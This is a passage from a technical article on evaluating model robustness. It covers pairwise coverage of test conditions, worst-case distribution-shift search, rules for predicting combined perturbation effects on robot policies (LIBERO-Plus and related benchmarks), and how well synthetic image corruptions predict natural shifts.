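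With k factors of v values each, the denominator is C(k,t) × vᵗ, where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. Three on/off factors have 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of values. (These include absences, so "fog without blur" counts as a pair.) Here are two suites for fog, blur and darkness, with four tests each:

| Test | One change at a time | Pairwise suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | base condition | base condition |
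| 2 | fog | blur and darkness |
| 3 | blur | fog and darkness |
| 4 | darkness | fog and blur |
| Pairs covered | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The one-at-a-time suite misses the three pairs in which two perturbations occur together, and the pairwise suite includes them without adding any tests. The number of tests that pairwise coverage saves grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three levels each have 405 pairs of values, and each test contains 45 of them, so pairwise coverage takes at least nine tests. Fewer than 20 are enough, while testing every combination takes 59,049.

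Pairwise testing guarantees only that every pair of values appears in at least one test. The pairwise suite in the table never combines fog, blur and darkness. It also never applies fog alone, so the evaluator can't measure how much fog lowers the score. If the classifier does badly on test 4, the cause could be the fog, the blur or the two together.

Testing a combination of conditions once also reveals less about a classifier than about an ordinary program. If two settings together trigger a bug in a program, one test with both settings will usually expose it. A classifier may get 60% of foggy, blurred pictures right, so the evaluator needs many such pictures to measure its accuracy on that combination. Lanus and Freeman point out that early coverage measures for training data recorded only whether a combination was present, although how often it occurs affects what a model learns.

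### Applying the count to training data

Lanus and her colleagues have used combinatorial coverage mostly to describe datasets. In a small example, Lanus and Freeman list four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and record whether each has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in woods or the ocean. The list contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so its coverage is 83%. No animal on the list has hair and lays eggs, and none lays eggs and lives in the ocean. An echidna would fill the first gap and a sea turtle the second. In other datasets, a missing pair may describe something that can't exist, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether it does.

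The same arithmetic can compare two datasets, by calculating what share of the pairs in the target data never occur in the training data. In one experiment that Lanus and Freeman report, a classifier trained on images of planes in Southern California performed worse on images from Northern California, while a classifier trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images covered of the northern pairs. This fits the idea that coverage predicts transfer, but the experiment compared only two regions, which may have differed in other ways too.

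Experiments in which researchers chose the data are more convincing. Adding a few target images to the training set raised accuracy more when those images filled missing combinations than when the same number were picked at random. On a modified set of handwritten digits, a model also did better on test images whose combinations all appeared in training than on images with new combinations.

The result still depends on which features the evaluator counts. Photographs don't come with a list of features, so researchers usually count metadata, such as the season or the resolution. Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage figures can mislead if they include features that don't affect the model or omit features that do. To check whether a feature matters, they describe a test in which researchers remove one combination at a time from the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare its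 performance on test images with and without that combination. In a set of satellite images of aircraft, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share found, and the maximum camera angle affected neither. The test can give evaluators a good reason to drop a recorded feature, but it can't show whether an unrecorded feature matters.

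### Predicting the combinations nobody ran

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, try to estimate accuracy on the larger combinations without running them. The user chooses several perturbations, such as scale, contrast and blur, each with a severity from 0 (off) to 5. Three perturbations give 6³ = 216 settings:

- 1 base condition;
- 15 settings with one perturbation;
- 75 settings with two;
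- 125 settings with all three.

TestifAI runs the 91 settings with at most two perturbations and records whether the model classifies each input correctly. It then trains a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the model's accuracy in the remaining 125. As perturbations are added, a smaller share of the settings has to be run. With four perturbations, only 171 of the 1,296 settings have two or fewer switched on.

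Arif and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, small photographs, street scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. They also ran every combination to check the predictions. With three perturbations, over 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. But that figure includes the 91 settings used in training, so up to 17% of the estimates for new settings could have been off by more than 10 points. In the harshest region, where all three perturbations had a severity of at least 3, the estimate of average accuracy was off by up to 11 points. In return, TestifAI ran the model 58% fewer times, and up to 83% fewer when it also stopped each test once the result had settled.

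The choice of settings matters as well as the number. When Arif and colleagues trained the forest on the same number of settings drawn at random from the whole space, its predictions were generally worse. Small combinations seem to contain much of the information about larger ones, at least for these tasks.

TestifAI can still go wrong if three perturbations interact in a way that no pair reveals, so Arif and colleagues suggest running some three-way tests where users suspect this. They say the tool is meant for exploring a family of perturbations that the user already has and isn't suited to discovering new ones. It can therefore help with missing combinations, but not with a missing axis.

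### Searching for a harmful shift

An evaluator can also describe a set of possible shifts and use an algorithm to find the most damaging one. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) does this by describing how the data arise and which parts of that process could change.

In their main example, a model predicts whether a patient has a disease from the patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there was one. Doctors order the test more often for sick patients, so the order is itself a sign of disease. If the hospital changes its testing policy, that sign changes its meaning. Write O = 1 if a doctor orders the test, A for age, and Y = 1 if the patient is sick. The shifted policy is:

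$$P_\delta(O=1 \mid A,Y) = \sigma\big(\eta(A,Y) + \delta_0(1-Y) + \delta_1 Y\big)$$

Here η is the log-odds of a test under the current policy, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The number δ₀ raises or lowers testing of healthy patients, δ₁ does the same for sick ones, and setting both to zero gives the current policy. The evaluator chooses a set Δ of plausible values, called a robustness set, and looks for the worst average loss within it:

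$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_\delta[\text{loss}]$$

The choice of Δ matters a lot because, with no limits, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital would do this, so it is useless as a warning. In a simulation, Thams and colleagues started with doctors who tested 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. They then let the log-odds of testing shift by the same amount for every patient, up to 2 in either direction. That allows testing rates of 5% to 73% for healthy patients and 27% to 95% for sick ones. The model's performance dropped more when testing fell than when it rose, a finding the hospital could act on.

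Searching the set exactly is difficult, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the current distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\text{loss}] \approx \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The vector g describes how fast the loss changes in each direction, and the matrix H describes how that rate changes. We can estimate both from data that follow the training distribution, without data from the shifted hospital. The approximation is generally better for small shifts.

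Thams and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The shifts it found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. One of them, among other changes, raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%. It reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size, so random testing would probably have missed it. When they allowed shifts four times as large, the average drop was 23 points. A statement such as "accuracy falls by at most 4 points" therefore means little unless it comes with the size of the shifts allowed.

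The search also covers only the kinds of cases found in the training data, because every shift in the set just makes those cases more or less common. A case with zero probability in training keeps zero probability however large δ becomes. For example, if no training face has a hat, no shift will produce one. The search is good at finding harmful mixtures of known conditions, but someone has to supply those conditions. The method also doesn't directly cover changes in how the same attributes look in an image, as with a new camera. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts omit important real changes, the worst case may be "overly optimistic and misleading".

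Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, reverse the search by fixing an unacceptable level of loss and looking for the smallest shift that causes it. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how large a shift is plausible. Their measure of a shift's size has one penalty for altering the data points and another for making some points more common, and the evaluator sets the balance between the two. They make the penalty for changing a label infinite, so the search never relabels an example the way the road authority did when it counted pickups as lorries. The evaluator still makes assumptions, but through the penalties instead of the boundary of a set of shifts.

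### When a finite test can support a general claim

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies what a limited number of tests can establish when the evaluator knows the universe exactly. The answer depends heavily on the type of claim.

One type concerns average performance in each of m environments, such as m different roads. If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator needs a number of tests proportional to m, because results from one road say nothing about another. Asking only for the worst road doesn't help, since any of them might be the worst. If the environments overlap, the same test results can serve many of them. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap by looking for the single test distribution q that comes closest to all the environments p₁ to pₘ:

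$$V = \min_q \max_i\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_i}{q}-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

The evaluator draws test cases from q and, for each environment, weights every result by pᵢ/q. To estimate all m averages to within ε, with probability at least 1 − α, it is enough to run a number of tests n of the order of:

$$n \approx \frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For example, suppose there are 12 kinds of road picture, and each road produces six of them equally often. There could then be 924 different roads, one for each way to choose six kinds from 12. If the evaluator tests all 12 kinds equally, each kind has a weight of either 2 or 0 for each road, and V is at most 1. Ignoring constant factors, the evaluator needs about 1/460 as many tests as it would if it tested each road separately.

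The other type of claim is that a model follows a rule without exception, or with at most a few errors. Testing can't reliably establish this. Wu and colleagues compare a program that never fails with one that fails on a block of W inputs at an unknown, random position. With N possible inputs and T tests, the chance that any test hits the block is at most about T × W / N. For a program that adds two 32-bit numbers, N is 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion. A program with 4.6 billion failing inputs would pass a billion tests about three times out of four.

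Those failures occur on about one in four billion inputs, so the result doesn't undermine claims about average accuracy. But it matters when a rare failure would be serious or when someone could search for one. Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, and say they expect something similar for neural networks.

The result also has exceptions. If the evaluator knows that the program belongs to a restricted family in which any wrong program fails on half of all inputs, a few random tests will almost certainly expose a wrong program. The tests then support a general claim because the evaluator knows something about how tested inputs relate to untested ones. Evaluators seldom know anything like this about a neural network.

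Even the positive result assumes that the evaluator fully knows the environments. Wu and colleagues leave the case of a partly specified universe, which is the usual case for a language model, to future work. They advise evaluators to state their assumptions about the range of tasks.

### If full coverage is impossible

A benchmark designer could fairly object that every list has gaps and that they are easy to point out. No test suite will contain every combination of ten factors, and no method described here can find an axis that nobody has thought of. If incomplete coverage were enough to reject a list, evaluators would have to reject every list.

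But a gap does less harm when the reader knows about it. If the road authority learns that nobody tested the classifier in darkness, it can run its own trial at night or use the classifier only by day. An evaluator can provide this information with little effort by stating the intended universe, the values tested on each axis, the share of pairs covered, and the known exclusions. The evaluator can't declare an axis that nobody has imagined, so the list also has to be open to additions. Khastgir likewise requires that stakeholders be able to add attributes to an operational design domain later.

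Khastgir's specification also has a stricter rule that would suit robustness reports. Anyone who defines a domain with a broad attribute must comply with everything under it, including parts the definition doesn't mention. Under this rule, an evaluator who reports a "weather" score would have to cover every kind of weather not explicitly excluded. The weather group in ImageNet-C, for example, has no rain, so its designers would have to add rain, list it as an exclusion, or choose a narrower name.

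## Can results on single axes predict what happens when several change at once?

Most robustness suites change one thing at a time because the number of combinations grows quickly. But in deployment, several things tend to differ from training at once. A robot moved to a new kitchen gets a different table, lighting and camera angle. Its single-axis scores can predict how well it will do there only if there is a rule for combining them.

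There are several plausible rules, and they disagree. Classifier 1, from the road-camera example, was 90% accurate on clear pictures, 60% in fog and 80% under blur. Its accuracy on pictures with both fog and blur could be:

- 60%, if the harder change decides the result. Blur then ruins only pictures that fog has already ruined.
- 53%, if losses multiply. Fog leaves two thirds of the correct answers intact, and 80% × 2/3 is 53%.
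- 50%, if losses add. Fog costs 30 points, blur costs 10, and they ruin different pictures.
- 40%, if the odds multiply. The odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 on clear pictures, 1.5 to 1 in fog and 4 to 1 under blur. Fog divides the odds by 6 and blur by 2.25, which leaves 0.67 to 1. Logistic regression, a standard model for success rates, combines effects this way unless the analyst adds an interaction term.

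### Fifteen pairs of changes on one robot policy

The most detailed test of these rules comes from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examines ten robot policies in simulation. It builds on 40 tasks from LIBERO, an earlier benchmark with tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Fei and colleagues reviewed existing test suites and chose seven axes: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. They generated 14,000 perturbed tasks and removed those that all or most of the policies solved, leaving 10,030 in the benchmark.

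Before that filtering, three of the policies had these success rates (in %):

| Policy | Base | Camera | Robot start | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

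For the pairwise experiment, Fei and colleagues used only OpenVLA-OFT. They left out the wording axis because the policy largely ignores its instructions, and tested the other six axes singly and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials for each condition. The single-axis scores in these runs differ somewhat from the main table (85.75% for backgrounds, for example, compared with 92.4%). The pairwise results don't include an unperturbed run, so the predictions here borrow the 97.1% from the main table. For four of the pairs, the rules predict:

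| Pair | Harder change alone | Losses multiply | Losses add | Odds multiply | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera + robot start | 39.1 | 23.1 | about 0 | 2.5 | 19.05 |
| Layout + light | 71.75 | 60.7 | 56.75 | 25.8 | 57.2 |
| Background + camera | 57.3 | 50.6 | 45.95 | 19.4 | 37.7 |
| Background + noise | 71.5 | 63.1 | 60.15 | 31.1 | 51.05 |

Multiplying the losses gives predictions that are too high for all 15 pairs, by 3 to 13 points. Adding them gives predictions that are too high for 7 pairs and too low for 8. Multiplying the odds gives predictions that are too low for all 15. So an evaluator could conclude from the same data that changes are worse together than separately, better together, or neither consistently, depending on which rule they take to mean "no interaction".

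Some of these results depend on the borrowed base score. Only 4 pairs would fall below the additive prediction if the true base were 100%, and 8 would if it were 95%. The conclusion about multiplying losses holds at any base score, and the one about odds holds at any base above about 93%.

### What the compositionality gap measures

Fei and colleagues summarise each pair of changes with a "compositionality gap". This is the covariance the two changes would have among successful trials if equal numbers of trials were run with neither change, only the first, only the second and both. The gap is positive if the changes occur together among the successes more often than they would if they were independent, and negative if less often.

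Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one, s₁₁ for the rate with both, and S for the sum of the four. The share of successes that have both changes is s₁₁/S, the share that have the first is (s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S, and the share that have the second is (s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S. The covariance is therefore:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2} = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}$$

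The gap is zero when losses multiply, meaning s₁₁ = s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀. For the camera and the robot's starting pose, the gap is (0.1905 × 0.971 − 0.573 × 0.391) / 2.1255², or about −0.009. Across all 15 pairs, using the same borrowed base, it ranges from about −0.016 to −0.004.

If losses add exactly, so that s₁₁ = s₁₀ + s₀₁ − s₀₀, the formula becomes:

$$\Delta = -\frac{(s_{00}-s_{10})(s_{00}-s_{01})}{S^2}$$

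This is negative whenever both changes do any harm. For layout and lighting, for example, the joint score is within half a point of the additive prediction, well inside sampling error, but the gap is still negative. An evaluator who measures robustness in points lost would say that these two changes don't interact.

Fei and colleagues conclude from the consistently negative gaps that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable", but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Their chi-square tests find a significant departure from independence for 12 of the 15 pairs. However, independence here again means that losses multiply, so the tests can't show whether that is the right rule. Fei and colleagues also attribute the gaps to entanglement in the policy's internal representations, although this experiment measured only success rates.

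The single-axis scores also predict the joint results fairly well. Ranking the 15 pairs by the multiplied prediction gives almost the same order as ranking them by their actual scores (the rank correlation is about 0.98). The predictions are on average 7 points too high, so they are more useful for identifying which combinations to worry about than for estimating exact success rates.

### Failures that need both changes

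Some of the results show an interaction that no choice of scale can remove. OpenVLA-OFT fails in 14.25% of trials with new backgrounds alone and in 42.7% with new camera positions alone. If every failure under both changes occurred in a case where one change alone would have caused a failure, the joint failure rate would be at most 14.25% + 42.7% = 56.95%, but it was 62.3%. If the single and joint trials drew on the same mix of scenes and perturbations, then in at least 5% of joint trials the policy failed where it would have succeeded under either change alone.

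Background and noise exceed their limit by 6 points. Two more pairs, background with layout and background with light, exceed theirs by less than a point, which could easily be chance. The other 11 pairs stay within their limits. (They may still contain failures of this kind, but the totals don't prove it.)

So "non-decomposable" seems right for at least two pairs, in the sense that even a complete list of single-axis failures would miss some of the joint ones. Both pairs include new backgrounds, which did the least harm of the six changes when applied alone. An evaluator who combined only the most damaging axes would have missed both pairs.

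### When the harder change dominates

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, an earlier study of robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. They compared the score under each pair of changes with the score under the harder change alone. In simulation, the two scores were within 6% for 16 of 21 pairs, and some pairs, such as new lighting with new distracting objects, were easier than the harder change alone. They concluded that researchers can study such factors individually.

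Their real robot succeeded in 91.7% of trials under base conditions and 52.8% with a new table texture. Adding a new background to the new texture gave 55.6%, and adding new distracting objects gave 50.0%. These results fit the rule that the harder change alone determines success, but they don't rule out multiplying or adding the losses. A new background alone left success at 88.9%, so for the new texture and background together, multiplying the losses predicts 51% and adding them predicts 50%. When one of the two changes is mild, all three rules make nearly the same prediction. The three scores with the new texture correspond to 19, 20 and 18 successes out of 36, too few trials to choose between the rules.

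The simulation results are harder to reconcile with those from LIBERO-Plus, where every score under two combined changes is 18% to 51% below the score under the harder change alone. Training may explain part of the difference. Xie and colleagues' simulated policies learned from several environments where the factors already varied, whereas OpenVLA-OFT learned from LIBERO's unperturbed demonstrations.

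Dominance also appears in image classifiers. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the three shifts that Wiles and colleagues had studied separately (spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen values). For example, they made colour predict shape in the training pictures and also left out one background colour. They compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets.

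Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but spurious correlation was an exception. It was harder alone than the other two shifts together, and adding either of them to it caused almost no further loss, possibly because little accuracy was left to lose. If a test set mixes three shapes and three colours evenly, a classifier that relies entirely on colour gets a third of the pictures right, which is no better than guessing, so a second shift can hardly lower its accuracy. The second shift might start to matter if developers fixed the spurious correlation, so these results are a poor guide to what would happen after such a fix.

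Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that help with one shift tend to help with others. Tests of single shifts may therefore be a reasonable guide for a researcher who only wants to choose a training method.

### Applying every change at once

Some benchmarks apply many changes together without testing pairs. In *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot benchmark with 14 perturbation axes, success fell by 30–50% under single perturbations and by more than 75% under several together. Two perturbations that each halve success independently would already reduce it by 75% together, so the larger drop need not mean that the perturbations interact.

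Its successor, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), has 28 tasks and 19 perturbations, with 200 trials for each task-perturbation pair. It also has a condition called "All", which applies every perturbation at once. Morgan and colleagues describe combinations as the most challenging conditions a model may face.

"All" can't be quite literal, since one language perturbation removes the instruction and another replaces it with an instruction for a different task. The combination may not be the worst case either. Morgan and colleagues found that enlarging an object often makes a task easier (a bigger banana is easier to scoop), so some changes may partly cancel others.

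A low score in a condition that combines several changes does little to help developers find the cause. If a policy already fails often before anything changes, there may also be little room to measure a joint effect. π0.5, one of the two policies Morgan and colleagues tested, succeeded in only 12.6% of trials on the two-armed tasks before they changed anything.

### When the ranking depends on the combination

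Predicting the order of several policies might be easier than predicting their success rates. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 policies under three combinations of changes. It reports how much of its unperturbed performance each policy retains, where 100 means no loss:

| Combination | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T1.5 | Mean of 12 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise, robot start | 52.4 | 43.0 | 14.1 | 16.5 |
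| Object size, action noise, image shift, vertical camera change | 3.5 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 8.5 |
| Eight changes, including occlusion and lighting | 0.9 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.9 |

A different policy ranks first under each combination. X-VLA ranks first under the first combination, tenth under the second and eleventh under the third, so someone who tested only the first could make a bad choice.

This doesn't show that the changes interact. The second combination adds changes that the first doesn't contain, and X-VLA may just be bad at handling shifted images. Xiao and colleagues ran their single-change tests on only two policies, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Rankings can also reverse just as sharply between one single axis and another. In LIBERO-Plus, UniVLA is the best of the ten policies with new starting poses but succeeds in only 4.3% of trials under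 camera changes, where π0-fast is the best.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Before any perturbation, π0.5 succeeds in 57.0% of trials, X-VLA in 22.9% and GR00T1.5 in 14.2%. Multiplying these rates by the retention scores gives a rough success rate under each combination. π0.5 has the highest rate in all three, so it is the best choice for someone who just wants the robot to finish its task. In the third combination, it would succeed in about 3% of trials and GR00T1.5 in about 1%.

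These scores also don't estimate the effect of a typical combination, because Xiao and colleagues selected for harmful ones. They screened 15 candidate combinations and, for each number of perturbation categories, kept the one that most harmed both reference policies without reducing both to zero. Before building the combinations, they used single-change tests to find sensitivities and set the strength of each change, and they defend the tests for both purposes.

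They also trained π0.5 further. Training on examples of the second combination raised its retention score on new scenarios by 31.8 points, while training on LIBERO-Plus's single-change examples raised it by 10.9. This might mean that training on separate changes doesn't fully carry over to combinations. But the LIBERO-Plus training set lacks action noise and changes in target object size, two of the four changes in that combination. A fairer comparison would use the same four changes in both training sets, separately in one and together in the other.

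### When single-axis tests are enough

Single-axis tests are usually better for finding weaknesses. If a policy's success rate falls from 97% to 37% when its arm starts in a new position, the developers know what to work on. They wouldn't know which changes caused the same fall if eight had been made at once.

Single-axis tests can also be enough to predict average performance if the changes seldom occur together. Suppose 2% of motorway frames are foggy, 20% are blurred, and the two are independent. Only 0.4% of frames then have both. Even if the classifier got all of those wrong, its overall accuracy would be only 0.4 percentage points lower than if it got them all right. This argument fails when the changes have a common cause, as with the robot in a new kitchen, or when a rare failure would be serious.

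When changes occur together, an evaluator can test a few pairs before relying on a rule for predicting their combined effect. Each test runs the same scenes under four conditions: the base, each change alone, and both changes together. If one rule predicts the tested pairs well, the evaluator has some reason to use it for the others, much as Arif and colleagues used pairs to predict larger combinations. It makes sense to choose pairs that are common in use or dangerous, including some whose separate effects are mild, because new backgrounds looked harmless in LIBERO-Plus until the camera also moved.

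The check also needs enough trials. At a success rate of around 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 trials and about 1 point with 2,000. The rules' predictions often differ by less than 10 points, so a few dozen trials on a real robot can reveal a large drop in success but will rarely show which rule is right.

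## Do the tested shifts resemble the variation that occurs in use?

A test suite can cover many conditions and still predict a model's performance in use poorly. To predict a classifier's accuracy on a motorway, an evaluator needs to test changes that match those found there in kind, strength and frequency. Evaluators seldom have labelled data from the place of use, so most of the evidence addresses the related question of whether models that perform well on artificially altered pictures also perform well on unaltered ones.

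### Robustness beyond what base accuracy predicts

The largest comparison comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a shift synthetic if it is made by modifying existing images, and natural if the test images are all unmodified. Synthetic tests take little work to create because the original images already have labels.

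As the comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50 showed, a network can do better under a shift just because it makes fewer mistakes in general. Taori and colleagues therefore ask how well a model does under the shift compared with what its base accuracy would lead one to expect. They call the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f in the base condition, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β gives the expected shifted accuracy for a given base accuracy. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the accuracies of 78 standard models, which were trained without special measures for robustness. If the line predicts that a model with 76% base accuracy will score 64% under the shift, and the model scores 67%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

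The result depends on the comparison group, since a different set of standard models could give a different line. A positive value also doesn't make a model a good choice, because a training method might lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when developers apply the method to a given model:

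$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images with small changes computed to fool it, shows why both measures are needed. On a test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness on the same test, which means they generally made more errors on those videos than an ordinary ResNet-50.

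### How well artificial changes predict natural ones

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions, an artistic restyling of the images, and adversarial attacks. (The 38 corruptions are really 20 kinds. Taori and colleagues counted most of them twice, once as a direct change to the image and once from the published ImageNet-C files, because the compression in those files can affect accuracy.) There were seven natural test sets:

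- ImageNetV2, which repeats the procedure used to collect the original ImageNet test images;
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings;
- two sets of single frames from videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust;
- two further tests on the same videos, which count the worst prediction among neighbouring frames;
- ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

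They then calculated whether the models with robustness to synthetic changes were also the ones with effective robustness to natural shifts. For four of the natural sets, the correlations were:

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
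| YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues conclude that an average over many corruptions isn't a comprehensive measure of robustness.

The correlation for ImageNetV2 may be low partly because there was little variation to predict. Among models trained on much more data, the best case was a drop of 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 expected from the standard models. When models differ this little, even a good predictor can produce a weak correlation.

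The video results look better for corruptions, possibly because video frames tend to contain the blur and compression damage that ImageNet-C imitates. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points. But training on greyscale images also raised it, by 1.8 points, and neither method helped consistently on the other natural sets. Taori and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

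Some single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on the natural sets better than others did, but training on those corruptions didn't produce substantial effective robustness on the same sets. So a brightness score might be a useful indicator as long as developers don't train on brightness. If they do, the score could rise without any improvement on natural images.

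Natural test sets also aren't samples of what any particular user will encounter. Taori and colleagues chose theirs because researchers used them widely. ImageNet-A is an extreme case, since its images are real but were selected because one network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. That jump results from the filtering, and an unfiltered collection of photos wouldn't have the same mix of images.

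Even ImageNetV2 has this problem to some extent. Models lose 11 to 14 points on it, but a later analysis found statistical biases in its image selection and estimated that correcting for them would reduce the drop to 3.6 points. Using unmodified photographs therefore avoids one source of unrealism, but evaluators still have to check how the photographs were chosen.

### Blurry photographs and French shopfronts

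Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, argue that artificial tests deserve more credit. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet category names together with the word "blurry". Every type of method that improved performance on the artificial test ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that training on artificial distortions helped somewhat with a very different shift. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. A standard ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary images from those categories and 63.9% on the renditions. The researchers then trained it with two kinds of distortion. AugMix combines simple operations such as shifting an image and reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes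 images through an image-processing network after scrambling some of the network's internal calculations. Training with both cut the error on renditions to 53.2% and left the error on ordinary images about the same.

But the same methods did little for a change of country. In a dataset of shopfronts from Google StreetView, the training images came from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, and a new camera system had taken them. Each test set changed one attribute and kept the others fixed. The error rates were:

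| Training method | Base | Old camera | 2017 images | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| With AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |

French shops differ from American ones in architecture and design, and distorting a picture of an American pharmacy doesn't reproduce those differences. On a fourth dataset, which varied the size, viewpoint and visibility of clothes, most gains under shift only matched the gains in the base condition.

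Hendrycks and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Their evidence supports this fairly well for blur, although the blur in Flickr photographs labelled "blurry" may differ from the blur in motorway camera images. They didn't make a similar comparison with photographs taken in real fog, snow or frost, so the claim about the other corruptions is mostly an extrapolation.

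The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. When Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-R, they also found substantial effective robustness (11.2 points), and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that no method helped with every shift. Blur and renditions change textures and fine detail, as many artificial corruptions do, while a new country changes the objects in the picture. An artificial corruption can therefore be a reasonable substitute for one natural change but not for another. The road authority might accept artificial blur in place of real blur, but it would need other evidence before using the classifier in a country with different lorries.

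### Choosing a more balanced set of corruptions

If some corruptions predict natural performance better than others, a designer could try to choose a more predictive set. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) developed a procedure for this in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. It groups corruptions by whether training on one improves performance on another, so the groups depend on how models respond rather than on the corruptions' names.

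They began with 40 candidate corruptions. For each pair, c₁ and c₂, they compared three networks with the same architecture: one trained on clean images only (s), one trained with c₁ (m₁), and one trained with c₂ (m₂). Write R for a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap between the two corruptions is:

$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

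Each fraction divides the benefit of training on the other corruption by the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose training on noise raises R for noisy images from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on blur raises it to 0.6. Blur training then provides half the benefit of noise training. If noise training provides a quarter of the benefit that blur training does on blurred images, the overlap is (0.5 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.375.

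The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. Describe each corruption by its list of 40 overlap scores.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar lists. Laugros and colleagues increased the number of groups until the average correlation between lists in the same group exceeded 0.5, which happened at six groups.
3. Draw the same number of corruptions at random from each group. The smallest group had three members, so the largest balanced suite had 6 × 3 = 18 corruptions.

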